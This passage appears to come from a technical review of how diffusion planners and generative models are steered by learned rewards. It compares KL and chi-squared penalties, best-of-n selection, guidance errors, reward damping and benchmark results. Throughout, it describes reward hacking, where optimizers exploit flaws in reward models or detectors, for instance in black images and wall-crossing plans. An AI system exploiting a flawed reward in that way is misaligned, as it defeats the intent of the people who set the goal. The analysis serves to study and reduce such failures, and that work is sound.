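One of their examples shows how much harm a mistake in the learned reward can do under each penalty. A model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two rare answers have a probability of 5% each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the learned reward swaps their values. All other answers are worth 0, and the learned reward scores them correctly. Without steering, the average true value is 0.30. At β = 10, the best policy under a KL penalty gives the worthless rare answer 94% of the time, and the average drops to 0.03. Under a chi-squared penalty, the best policy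 gives that answer 32% of the time and the decent answer 68% of the time, for an average of 0.34. Neither policy finds the excellent answer, because the learned reward scores it as worthless.

They compared a combined chi-squared and KL penalty with direct preference optimization, a common method with a built-in KL penalty. The task was summarizing online posts with a small language model, and GPT-4o was the judge. At a usual setting (β = 20 and one pass through the data), the win rates against a baseline were nearly equal, at 56.5% for the combined penalty and 55.8% for direct preference optimization. At β = 200 and four passes, the combined penalty still won 51.6% of comparisons, while direct preference optimization won 0.5%. The combined penalty therefore helped mainly when the settings were badly chosen. In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF task, the gap was also small at the best settings.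 Chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy.

Chi-squared belongs to the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that also includes KL and the logarithm of the largest increase in any plan's probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting a Rényi divergence stricter than KL keeps the average proxy reward finite for some heavy tails. In their experiments, stricter divergences also kept proxy and true reward in better agreement than KL did. Their theory covers tails like exp(−√t) but not tails as heavy as 1/t².

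### Pessimistic selection

The same limit on trust applies to best-of-n. It makes no plan more than n times as likely as in a single draw, so if the reward model's typical error is ε, the average error of the selected plans is at most ε√n. With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.2 for the best of four draws and 1, the whole scale, for the best of 100. In their 2025 paper on best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss grows at about this rate in some problems. An engineer usually cannot tell which n is best for a given task.

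Their alternative samples from the distribution that is best under a chi-squared penalty. The program takes these steps:

1. Draw a batch of answers and score them.
2. Find a cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, β(score − λ)) over the batch is 1.
3. Draw new answers one at a time, and accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, β(score − λ)).
4. Return the first accepted answer, or a final fresh draw if the program accepts none.

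The program never accepts answers below the cutoff, and above it the chance of acceptance rises linearly with the score, not exponentially. More draws make the sampling more accurate but not more selective, because β alone sets the strength of the steering. Cannell's second premise depends on this separation between computing power and steering. The guaranteed level of performance does not fall as the number of draws grows, but someone still has to choose β.

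When the score is right, this kind of caution has the cost that Gao complained of, since brilliant but unusual plans remain rare.

### Lowering scores far from the data

Another remedy changes the reward itself. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, worked on designing DNA, RNA and images with a method called BRAID. It estimates how uncertain the reward model is about each design, subtracts that uncertainty g from the estimated reward, and tilts toward the result:

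π(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β(R(x) − g(x))).

One way to get the lower estimate is to train several reward models on resampled data and use the lowest score. A design then gets a high score only if every model scores it highly.

BRAID keeps the KL penalty because the two safeguards help prevent different failures. The penalty keeps designs close to what the diffusion model learned to generate, such as DNA that resembles real DNA. But the diffusion model was trained on far more examples than the reward model, so a valid design can still be too unlike the reward model's training examples to be scored reliably. For a planner, this would be a realistic plan of a type that nobody has scored.

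In the DNA experiment, Uehara and colleagues removed the top 5% of sequences from the training data and judged new designs with a separate network trained on other measurements. BRAID's designs scored higher than those from guided diffusion and those from the same training without the uncertainty term. The RNA results were similar. With images, ordinary training quickly raised the learned beauty score, but the pictures no longer reliably showed the animal in the prompt. BRAID produced more attractive pictures that still reliably showed the animal.

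The method's guarantee assumes that the true reward is always within g of the estimate. This is hardest to ensure for unusual plans, where it matters most. Reward models trained on the same misleading data can all make the same mistake. For example, at a call center where every recorded score is a count of closed calls, the models would all rate hanging up highly, and the estimated uncertainty would be close to zero.

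## Why practical guidance pushes harder than the theory intends

So far we have assumed that the planner samples exactly from its target distribution, even when the reward is wrong. Practical guidance methods rarely sample exactly. Even with a perfect reward and behavior model, common methods can move plans further from the recordings than they should for the engineer's chosen β, and can remove most of the plans' variety. In other situations, the same methods push too weakly and miss options that exact tilting would find.

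### What exact guidance needs

A diffusion model removes noise gradually, so guidance has to act on plans that are still partly noise, while the reward applies only to finished plans. To sample exactly from the tilted distribution, a program would have to do the following at each noise level i:

1. Take the current noisy plan τⁱ and find every clean plan it could become, with the probability of each.
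2. Compute exp(βR(τ)) for each of those clean plans.
3. Average the results, weighted by the probabilities. Call this average hᵢ(τⁱ).
4. Push the noisy plan in the direction that raises ln hᵢ fastest.

Lu's lecture notes derive this in a few lines. Tilting the clean plans and then adding noise multiplies each noisy plan's ordinary probability by hᵢ/Z. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the direction that leads to the tilted distribution is the one the behavior model has already learned plus the gradient of ln hᵢ.

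The average in step 3 is hard to compute because there are far too many clean plans to go through. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that earlier methods replace this average with an easier quantity and so do not converge to the tilted distribution. Diffuser trains its network J with squared error, so J learns the average reward of the possible clean plans, not the average of the exponentials. Diffusion posterior sampling averages the plans themselves and then scores the result, so if half of the possible paths pass a tree on the left and half on the right, it scores a path that hits the tree.

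For small β, ln hᵢ is close to β times the average reward, so the average reward is a good substitute. The two differ more as β grows. For example, suppose that at β = 1 a noisy plan has a 99% chance of becoming an ordinary route that scores 0 and a 1% chance of becoming a shortcut that scores 10. If a small change raises the shortcut's chance to 2%, the average reward rises by only 0.1, but ln hᵢ rises by 0.69. Guidance by average reward therefore pushes toward the shortcut about seven times too weakly. In a two-dimensional test, Lu and colleagues found that their method had its greatest advantage over older methods at high β.

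Lu and colleagues train a network to compare noisy samples within a batch and predict each one's share of the total exponential reward. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the network's gradient is exactly the one in step 4. They used it to choose single actions, and it averaged 86.6 on nine simulated walking and running tasks, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser, though the two systems also differ in other ways. The exponentials can make training unstable, so the method normalizes them within each batch, which adds a bias that shrinks as the batch grows. A rare plan that dominates the true average still can't influence the network unless it appears in a batch.

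### A case with an exact answer

Other methods estimate hᵢ by drawing k clean plans that the noisy plan could become and averaging their exponential rewards. Each draw takes computing time, so k is often small. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, worked out the effect of a small k in a case simple enough to solve. When k is 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the push is the gradient of β times the drawn plan's reward. Over many small steps, the random differences between draws average out, leaving β times the gradient of the average reward. A perfectly trained J would supply the same gradient, so the result is also relevant to Diffuser.

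They assumed that plans follow a bell curve and that the reward falls with the square of the distance from an optimum. Imagine a driving planner whose recorded speeds average 50 km/h with a standard deviation of 5, and a reward that is highest at 65. Let x be β times the variance of the recorded speeds. Exact tilting moves the average a fraction 2x/(1 + 2x) of the way to the optimum and divides the variance by 1 + 2x. One-sample guidance moves the average by a fraction

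√(πx) · exp(−x) · erfi(√x),

where erfi is a standard function called the imaginary error function, and it multiplies the variance by exp(−2x).

| x | Move toward the optimum, exact | Move, one-sample | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.018 |

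With weak steering, exact tilting and one-sample guidance give nearly the same results. Above x ≈ 0.85, one-sample guidance overshoots the optimal speed. At x = 2, exact tilting gives an average speed of 62 km/h with a standard deviation of 2.2 km/h, while one-sample guidance gives 69 km/h with a standard deviation of 0.7 km/h. The guided planner therefore drives too fast and at nearly the same speed every time. Its KL divergence from the recorded speeds is 8.9 nats, compared with 3.3 for exact tilting, and its average reward is lower than exact tilting's.

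One-sample guidance overshoots because it doesn't account for how much the plan can still change. Early in denoising, a noisy plan could become many different clean plans, and later steps can still steer it. Exact guidance accounts for this by dividing the push by 1 + 2βs², where s² is the variance of the clean plans that are still possible. At x = 2, the correct push starts at a fifth of full strength and rises as the plan becomes clear. One-sample guidance pushes at full strength throughout, so the excess accumulates.

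The size of the error depends on the sampler. Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas describe a sampler whose only randomness is the starting noise. Diffuser adds fresh noise at every step, and repeating the calculation for such a sampler gives a move of 1 − exp(−2x) and a remaining variance of (1 − exp(−4x))/(4x). At x = 2 these are 0.98 and 0.12, so the average speed is just under 65 km/h. This planner never overshoots, but it behaves as if the engineer had chosen a larger β. Dandapanthula and Boffi also found an error that partly offsets this excess. The theory requires a noise schedule that is numerically unstable near the start, and the schedules that engineers use instead make guidance somewhat too weak.

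Drawing more guesses eventually corrects the problem, since the estimate of hᵢ becomes exact as k grows, but progress is very slow. The extra draws help by giving more weight to the best guesses, and the best of k draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 ln k) standard deviations from the average. To double that distance, k must rise from 8 to 4,096, for example. But the correction that exact guidance requires grows in proportion to the distance from the optimum.

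### Choosing between different kinds of plan

Recorded plans often fall into separate clusters, such as overtaking a slow truck and waiting behind it. Exact guidance can draw a noisy plan toward a distant cluster if the rewards there are high enough, because it averages the exponentials of the rewards. One-sample guidance usually cannot, because if the noisy plan already resembles overtaking, the guess drawn from it will nearly always be another way of overtaking.

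Dandapanthula and Boffi prove this for two equally common clusters whose rewards differ by a fixed amount, with no slope between them to follow. Guidance with any finite number of guesses then picks the better cluster half the time, as if there were no reward. In their simulation it did so 50.2% of the time, compared with 99.3% for exact tilting. Selecting the best of n guided samples picks the better cluster with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or 99.6% for eight samples. This probability does not depend on β, so n becomes a second control over the strength of steering. Guidance favored the better cluster in a further test with a smooth reward, so the complete failure requires a reward with no usable slope.

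In one test, samples were spread over the squares of a checkerboard and the reward peaked at one point. Exact tilting left a total variance of 0.46, while one-sample guidance left 1.93 because many samples stayed in squares far from the peak. One-sample guidance can therefore leave plans too spread out across clusters, even though it squeezes them too tightly within a cluster.

This weakness may protect a planner from some bad plans. Exact tilting can choose a one-in-a-million plan almost every time if the plan's score is high enough. Guidance would rarely find that plan unless the score rose steadily along the way to it. A guided planner is more likely to start with an ordinary plan and push it too far, for example by overtaking at an unusual speed when it would have been better to wait. Adding best-of-n selection helps the planner wait when it should, but also makes it more likely to find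 the rare plan.

### Damping the push

The formula for the correct push leads to a fix that Dandapanthula and Boffi call reward damping. The program replaces β with β/(1 + 2βs²) at each step, so guidance starts gently and reaches full strength at the end. For a single bell curve with the same spread in every direction, this gives exactly the tilted distribution and takes no extra computing. Using a smaller constant β would not give that distribution. In the speed example, a constant β low enough to give the right average would leave 31% of the variance instead of the correct 20%. For real models nobody knows s², so engineers have to tune the value they use in the formula.

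They tested damping on FLUX.1, an image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward measured how much brighter a circle in the upper right was than the rest of the picture. For a prompt about a welder, ordinary guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder, while damped guidance kept the welder and still scored highly. When the reward was blueness, ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while damped guidance kept the fox orange and turned its sweater and the background blue. They used four images per setting and adjusted the damping from prompt to prompt, so these comparisons illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

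In another test with numerical results, the prompt asked for a diner with a neon sign that included the word "ECLIPSE". A second AI model estimated the probability that the word was clearly visible, and that estimate also determined the reward.

| Method | Average for one image | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| One-sample guidance | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Eight-sample guidance | 0.78 | 0.91 |
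| Damped guidance | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Ordinary guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise. Damped guidance scored higher than no guidance, but with 20 images per method, the difference is within the margin of error. Selection helped every method, and the choice of guidance made little difference after that.

Damping does not help a planner choose between clusters, and probably no fast method samples exactly in every case. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite a 2026 proof by Ankur Moitra, Andrej Risteski and Dhruv Rohatgi that exact reward tilting is NP-hard even with certain quadratic rewards. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every instance, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The result concerns the worst case, and the speed example shows that some quadratic rewards are easy.

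When steering is mild, a program can still sample exactly by accepting or rejecting finished plans according to their scores. With scores between 0 and 1, this takes up to exp(β) draws per accepted plan on average, so a robot that replans several times a second could use it only at low β. Ordinary guidance is already accurate in roughly the same settings where exact sampling needs few draws.

### Classifier-free guidance

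Classifier-free guidance has no reward gradient, but it has a similar problem. At every step, the program combines the model's directions with and without the condition c:

γ × (direction with c) + (1 − γ) × (direction without c).

A weight γ of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. For larger weights, *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) showed that the samples generally do not follow the sharpened distribution one would expect from the formula. That distribution is proportional to p(τ|c)^γ · p(τ)^(1−γ), and in it the plans that best fit the condition become more common.

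The noisy steps are again the reason. Sharpening a distribution and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then sharpening. To end at the sharpened distribution, a sampler would need to sharpen first, but classifier-free guidance sharpens after the noise is added, at every noise level. Bradley and Nakkiran solved an example in which samples have a variance of 2 without the condition and 1 with it. The table gives the variance at several guidance weights, for samplers with and without fresh noise at each step.

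| Weight γ | Sharpened distribution | Guidance with fresh noise | Guidance without fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 2.2 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

Guidance concentrates the samples more than the sharpened distribution does at every weight above 1. Physical Intelligence uses weights from 1.3 to 2.2 for its robots. If those weights follow the same convention, the excess is small at the low end and moderate at the high end. Bradley and Nakkiran also proved that, with fresh noise and very small steps, guidance with weight γ is equivalent to alternating between ordinary conditional denoising and a small correction toward a distribution sharpened with weight 2γ − 1. A guidance weight of 3 therefore produces corrections toward a distribution sharpened with weight 5.

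In a second example, with two well-separated clusters, the sharpened distribution is almost the same as the chosen cluster. Guidance still moved the samples away from that cluster's center, so too little variety does not always fully explain the error.

In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instead represent the version of the model without a condition as a single bell curve. They argue that this version is usually cruder, since its images are much worse. They represent the version with a condition as several clusters around the same center. Guidance then multiplies each cluster's difference from the center by γ. It also concentrates samples around the one generated from a starting noise of exactly zero, but only up to a limit, so the samples do not all become identical. They found both effects in large image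 models.

Magnifying a difference in the data makes a planner extrapolate. If episodes labeled as high quality are on average 10% faster than the rest, a weight of 2 pushes the planner toward plans about 20% faster, whether or not anyone recorded successful ones at that speed. This is consistent with Amin and colleagues' warning about high weights.

### Drift and reward hacking in image models

Most evidence on how inexact steering combines with a flawed reward comes from images, although guidance also fails in robot and maze planning. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies noise optimization, which repeatedly adjusts an image model's random input noise to raise the finished image's score, without changing the model. An earlier method, direct noise optimization, limits how unusual the noise can become, but this did not prevent reward hacking. When the reward was darkness, the method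 produced almost completely black images and left out the white cat in the prompt. Zhai and colleagues proved that two similar noise inputs can produce very different distributions of images, so the limit has to apply to the images themselves. The glucose experiment likewise showed that similar actions can have very different consequences.

Their own method, MIRA, adds a penalty based on an estimate of the KL divergence between the new images and those the model would otherwise have produced. They measured drift as the distance, on a standard metric, between the results and a set of 900 ordinary images from the same model. It was 0.281 for direct noise optimization and 0.063 for MIRA. In a study, 100 participants preferred MIRA's images in about 80% of comparisons, but in only 56% with a larger image model. In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) attribute some of this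 hacking to fine patterns that people barely notice but reward models score highly, and their method searches only over the coarse features of the noise.

Hacking and drift went together in these experiments, but MIRA's images also had lower rewards, so the penalty may have helped mainly by making the method optimize less. Testing this requires a comparison at equal reward. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) reported one in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. They trained image models by reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty toward the original model. The penalty slowed reward growth, but the hacking looked much the same once both kinds of run had reached comparable rewards. They describe this finding without giving measurements, and it concerns training rather than guidance.

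Of all the distributions with a given average reward, the tilted one has the smallest KL divergence from the base distribution. At that reward, a penalty cannot reduce the drift below this minimum. It can only prevent drift that adds no reward, such as the overshoot in the speed example, where 8.9 nats produced less reward than 3.3 would have. Better sampling removes that extra drift without lowering the reward. If the tilted distribution itself favors images that exploit the reward model, engineers have to accept a lower reward or change what they are rewarding.

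Liang and colleagues tried changing the reward. Image models trained only on a test of whether the right objects appear learned to draw them with little or no background. Adding a second reward based on human preferences restored richer scenes and delayed the reward hacking. With long enough training, the models still ended up relying on shortcuts, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping training early.

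## What experiments with diffusion planners show

Most tests of diffusion planners use standard simulations in which an agent crosses a maze, a body runs or hops, or a robot arm moves objects. The simulations come with recorded behavior, and the planner learns only from these recordings. Researchers usually scale the planner's score so that 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches a reference expert.

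### Routes made from familiar pieces

Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser on recordings of a controller that traveled between random locations, then tested it in three mazes. Given a start and a goal, Diffuser filled in a route and averaged 119.5, above the reference expert's score. Implicit Q-learning, which learns the value of actions instead of planning, averaged 47.0. When the goal changed from episode to episode, Diffuser scored 129.4 without retraining, while a version of implicit Q-learning adapted to changing goals scored 16.9.

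A conventional search method that knew the true dynamics of the mazes, and so had no model errors to exploit, averaged only 16.2. It struggled because the agent earns no reward until it reaches the goal, which can take hundreds of steps, leaving the search with little feedback to guide it. Diffuser's advantage here is therefore evidence that it plans well over long distances, but it is little evidence about whether Diffuser resists exploitation.

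Diffuser with reward guidance averaged 77.5 on running and hopping tasks, compared with 51.9 for plain imitation and 78.9 for the best earlier method. Janner and colleagues also trained one model on 10,000 demonstrations of block stacking. It scored 58.7 without guidance, 58.9 when guided to rearrange blocks to match a reference, and 45.6 when guided to stack blocks in a particular order. Two earlier algorithms scored zero on both guided tasks. A planner can thus be steered toward a specific new arrangement with little loss of performance, at least when the demonstrations contain all the necessary movements.

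Diffuser assembled V-shaped paths from recordings that contained only straight ones. Because V-shaped paths are plausible under the trained model, a KL penalty or a quantilizer meant to restrain the planner might hardly discourage them.

The claim that samples stay near the data is therefore more likely to hold for short pieces of a plan than for whole plans. This matters when pieces that are harmless on their own are harmful together. Suppose some call-center staff check a caller's identity and then change the address on the account, while others skip the check because the caller only wants to know the opening hours. A planner that joined the wrong pieces could skip the check and change the address. Marks's argument that harmful plans are rare in human recordings doesn't rule this out, because a plan can be absent from the recordings and still be easy to assemble from them. The risk depends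 on how well the planner keeps later steps consistent with earlier ones, which may be difficult for Diffuser because each denoising step compares only neighboring moments.

### Plans that pass through walls

Sometimes the pieces do not fit together, and Diffuser plans a route through a wall. In *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2023) proposed a way to detect such plans without a map of the maze. Their method adds a large amount of noise to a finished plan, has the diffusion model remove it, and measures how far the restored plan is from the original. The average distance over several tries is called the restoration gap. It should be small for a familiar kind of plan and larger for one that crosses a wall, because the model has learned only feasible routes.

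In the large maze, the wall-crossing plans had larger restoration gaps, and plans with larger gaps performed worse. The gap also predicted performance better than two measures borrowed from image generation. Lee and colleagues proved that a threshold on the gap rarely misclassifies a plan, but only by assuming that the model already responds much more strongly to infeasible plans than to normal ones. Restoration might also change an unusual but feasible route, and the test would then reject a good plan.

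The researchers then trained a network to predict the gap and used its gradient to push plans toward smaller gaps during denoising. The average score in the large maze rose from 123.5 to 135.4, while scores in the two smaller mazes rose by two points or less. On the running and hopping tasks, the average score rose from 75.3 to 81.2.

The gap predictor makes errors too, and guidance can exploit them. A detector of strange plans can therefore work well as a test but become unreliable when a planner optimizes against it. To reduce this problem, Lee and colleagues added a penalty for plans whose predicted gap depends heavily on a few isolated moves, since a truly bad plan usually goes wrong over a longer stretch. The penalty raised the score in the large maze to 143.9.

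Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, chose random pairs of start and goal in the large maze, drew several plans for each pair, and checked whether any crossed a wall. With Diffuser, 50% of the pairs had at least one plan that crossed a wall among 10, and 66% had at least one among 30. If every plan had the same independent chance of failing, the second figure would be about 88%, so the failures must be concentrated in certain difficult pairs.

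Their remedy, LoMAP, pulls the plan back toward the recordings during denoising:

1. Estimate the clean plan that the current noisy plan will become.
2. Find the recorded plans most similar to it, between 5 and 20 of them.
3. Add noise to these recorded plans until they are as noisy as the current one.
4. Find the main directions in which they differ from one another, and remove any part of the current plan that lies outside those directions.

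With LoMAP, 35% of the pairs had at least one bad plan among 10, and 38% had at least one among 30. Tripling the number of plans barely raised the percentage, so about a third of the pairs remained difficult while the rest became fairly reliable.

Lee and Choi attribute infeasible plans mainly to inexact reward guidance, and they show that its error can grow with the square root of the number of values in a plan. Inexact guidance can't be the whole explanation, because these maze plans used no reward guidance. The planner received only a start and a goal, and even this mild steering produced impossible routes.

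Diffuser does use reward guidance for running and hopping. On those tasks, Lee and Choi measured the error between each planned next state and the state that the simulator's true physics would produce. LoMAP reduced this error on all nine datasets, by between 8% and 39%, and the average score rose from 77.5 to 82.8. Both planners used guidance, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the original error came from guidance.

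LoMAP helped most in mazes where the agent is a four-legged robot. It raised Diffuser's average success rate there from 13.3% to 34.2%. A two-level planner, which first chooses intermediate goals and then plans the movements between them, improved from 55.3% to 86.7%. Without LoMAP, some of its intermediate goals led through walls.

In these tasks, staying closer to the data usually made plans more successful, which is the incentive for realistic plans that Cannell was counting on. Lee and Choi acknowledge that their method may discourage new behavior. But when they steered toward rare plans, they found usable shortcuts that Diffuser had missed, along with impossible routes through walls. In the examples they plotted, adding LoMAP removed the impossible routes and kept the shortcuts.

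### Steering around a danger zone

Engineers sometimes steer a planner away from something instead of toward a reward. Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, placed a circular danger zone near a narrow corner of the large maze and ran 100 episodes with random starts and goals. They compared their own planner with Diffuser, which had no information about the zone, and SafeDiffuser, an earlier method that corrects the plan during denoising to keep it out of the zone.

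| Planner | Reached the goal | Hit a wall | Entered the danger zone | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 52% | 26% | 21% | 1% |
| SafeDiffuser | 36% | 40% | 23% | 1% |
| Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

SafeDiffuser's corrections made the agent hit walls more often and did not reduce its visits to the danger zone. The reported safety margin indicates that the planned paths stayed just outside the zone, but the agent could not always follow them and entered the zone in 23 episodes. A plan can satisfy a safety rule and still result in the agent breaking it if enforcing the rule moves the plan too far from anything the agent can do.

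Yang and colleagues call this manifold rupture. They prove that if the part of a correction that points away from the data is sufficiently larger than the model's pull, the next denoising step moves the plan further from the data on average. In every episode, at least one correction was stronger than the model's pull. When a correction was active, the median was 79 times as strong as the pull, and the largest was more than 4,000 times. These figures include the whole correction, not only the part that points away from the data, so rupture is likely, but they don't prove that it caused each failure.

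The effect was much smaller on other tasks. When Yang and colleagues limited how high a walking or hopping body could rise, SafeDiffuser scored 0.332 on walking, compared with 0.349 for Diffuser, and 0.442 on hopping, compared with 0.444. These scores use a scale where 1 equals the usual 100. Corrections may be more damaging in a maze because the route out of a danger zone can lead into a wall.

Their own planner avoids the conflict by dealing with danger before denoising begins. It groups recorded states into clusters and links two clusters if the recordings contain a move from one to the other. It then deletes the dangerous clusters, finds the best remaining route, and uses a diffusion model only to plan the short segments of that route. The 98% figure comes from the best of nine clustering settings, but even the worst reached 85%. Success fell to 80% when the planner ignored how often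 the recordings contained each link. On the walking task, replacing the diffusion model with simple curves between the same safe states reduced the score from 0.496 to 0.024 or less. Restricting the planner to familiar behavior therefore helped both in choosing the route and in planning its segments.

The maze also shows that Marks's argument about the vases covers only things that the recorded agents had reason to avoid. People had avoided the vases in the recordings, but Yang and colleagues added the danger zone to an existing maze, so Diffuser could not have learned to avoid it from the maze recordings.

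### When planners cling to the data

In *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, Jeon, Min and Park (2025) make the opposite complaint, that diffusion planners prefer familiar plans and miss better ones. In one test, an agent has to pick up gold that lies off the shortest route before reaching the goal. In another, a robot arm can place blocks in either of two locations. The reward has a wide, low peak around one and a narrow, high peak around the other, and the planner has to find the narrow one.

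The planner first generates a varied set of complete plans. It then cuts each plan at a random point, keeps the beginning, adds some noise to the whole plan, and denoises it again with guidance. Finally, it chooses the highest-scoring plan from both rounds. The table compares average scores for this method, a single guided plan from Diffuser, and best-of-n.

| Task | One guided plan | Best-of-n | Tree-guided planner |
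|---|---|---|---|
| Gold in a maze, fixed goal | 6.8 | 21.1 | 43.7 |
| Gold in a maze, changing goal | 8.8 | 44.9 | 72.4 |
| Robot arm with two peaks | 31.1 | 35.7 | 66.8 |

On the arm task, the simpler methods tended to put all the blocks at the wide peak. Increasing the number of samples from 6 to 24 raised the best-of-n score only from 34.8 to 37.2. This resembles Dandapanthula and Boffi's result that practical guidance has trouble choosing between separate clusters of plans. The second round of denoising accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The score was 35.5 without that round and 66.6 without the step that makes the first plans more varied.

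Finding the narrow peak is useful here because it is the better location. If the peak came from an error in the reward, the same method would still find it more often than ordinary guidance would. Overcoming the planner's bias toward familiar plans therefore also removes some of the protection that bias gives against such errors.

When Jeon and colleagues guided a maze plan toward an intermediate goal, the result was often either a poor route or an impossible one. Guidance that is too weak leaves the plan close to the training data, while guidance that is too strong can push it away from the data and make it impossible to carry out before it produces the new route.

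They also varied the strength of guidance in their own planner over an eightfold range.

| Guidance strength | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with two peaks | 67.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 64.0 |
| Robot arm, one target per block | 38.1 | 38.6 | 37.8 | 36.0 |

A middle strength scored best on both tasks, as Cannell would expect, though other strengths scored only slightly worse. These scores don't measure how many plans became infeasible at each strength. The planner also repairs and selects its plans, which may make it less sensitive to strength than plain guidance. An engineer can't use one setting for every task. In the gold task, the best strength depended on how far the gold was from the usual route, and Lee and Choi chose among strengths from 0.0001 to 0.3 for running and hopping.

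Jaesik Yoon and colleagues introduced Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion in 2025, combining a diffusion planner with tree search over partial plans. Jeon and colleagues say it explores one action at a time and uses a value estimator trained for the task. They expect it to do well with a single goal but to pursue nearby goals over more valuable distant ones, and they report that their own planner beats it on standard mazes. Their assessment is of a competing method, but it suggests that adding tree search does not by itself guarantee the strong optimization that one of Cannell's commenters expected.

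### Selecting from many unguided plans

Selection can avoid the distortions of guidance because the model generates every plan as it normally would. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Haofei Lu and colleagues (2025) compared designs for diffusion planners and used their findings to build Diffusion Veteran. This planner uses best-of-n selection, with a separate network (the critic) scoring the plans. In *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Diffusion Veteran and varied n.

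| Tasks | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping | 60.2 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Mazes, simple agent | 39.7 | 125.4 | 141.9 | 158.5 | 164.2 |
| Mazes, four-legged robot | 71.0 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 75.0 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 52.9 | 71.4 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 67.2 |

Most of the benefit came from the first few draws. On the last two groups of tasks, the average score was lower with 500 draws than with 50. The clearest case was a medium-sized maze for the four-legged robot, where the score rose from 66.6 with one plan to 86.4 with the best of five, then fell to 62.2 with the best of 500, which was worse than no selection. In a similar maze with different recordings, however, the score kept rising and reached 84.6 at 500 draws.

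Ki and colleagues attribute the declines to a failure of the critic. With enough draws, a few plans will be unlike the training data, and the critic will overrate some of them. The score then goes up while the real result gets worse, as Gao described. Repeated selection could plausibly have this effect, because the planner chooses again at every step and can favor overrated plans each time. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because their pictures of overrated plans come from the large maze with the simple agent, where the best of 500 had the highest score of any n they tried with the rebuilt planner.

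It is hard to tell from these results how much better selection is than guidance. In the four-legged robot's mazes, guided Diffuser scored 13.3, while the rebuilt planner, Diffusion Veteran, scored 79.9 when selecting from 50 plans. But Diffusion Veteran scored 71.0 with only a single plan, so most of the difference came from other parts of its design. For example, it uses a different type of network, plans only every fifteenth state, and leaves the actions to a separate model. Selection made a larger difference on running and hopping, where a single plan scored 60.2 and the best of 50 scored 83.0, compared with 77.5 for guided Diffuser.

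Ki and colleagues' alternative, Prior Guidance, changes the noise from which denoising starts. A trained diffusion model can turn each starting noise into a plan without any further randomness. Prior Guidance keeps that model fixed and trains a small network to choose a distribution of starting noise that leads to high-value plans, with a penalty for departing from the usual distribution. If every starting noise leads to a different plan, the KL divergence between two distributions of noise equals the KL divergence between the resulting distributions of plans. The penalty, which is easy to calculate, then also limits how far the distribution of plans can move from the original model's. The equality is only approximate when the number of denoising steps is limited.

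Prior Guidance draws only one plan at each step and performs about as well as the original Diffusion Veteran, which draws 50. In the order of the table, Prior Guidance averaged 84.6, 164.6, 83.4 and 81.3, and Diffusion Veteran averaged 83.5, 163.6, 83.2 and 83.8. The main advantages of Prior Guidance are that it needs less computation when the planner runs and has an explicit restraint. An engineer still has to choose how strong to make that restraint, and Ki and colleagues tried weights from 0.001 to 50.

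### Whether bad plans fail harmlessly

Cannell predicted that plans far from the data would be incoherent and therefore harmless. These experiments support the first part. Plans that cross walls or break the laws of physics do not work, and pulling them back toward the data usually improves the score.

The evidence is much weaker for the second part, that failed plans are harmless. A robot still moves when its plan doesn't work, and SafeDiffuser's agent entered the danger zone in nearly a quarter of its episodes while following plans meant to avoid it. This does no harm in a simulated maze but could injure someone on a real road. The failures are harmless only in the narrower sense that they don't achieve anything ambitious, which may be enough to rule out a complicated fraud.

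These benchmarks mostly use the true task reward, so they can hardly show whether off-data plans also succeed in unwanted ways. An agent that reaches the goal by a bizarre route still counts as successful. The benchmarks do expose errors in a learned critic, as the results with 500 draws suggest, because the critic only estimates the true reward. But the goal itself is rarely wrong in these tasks, so they rarely test reward hacking.

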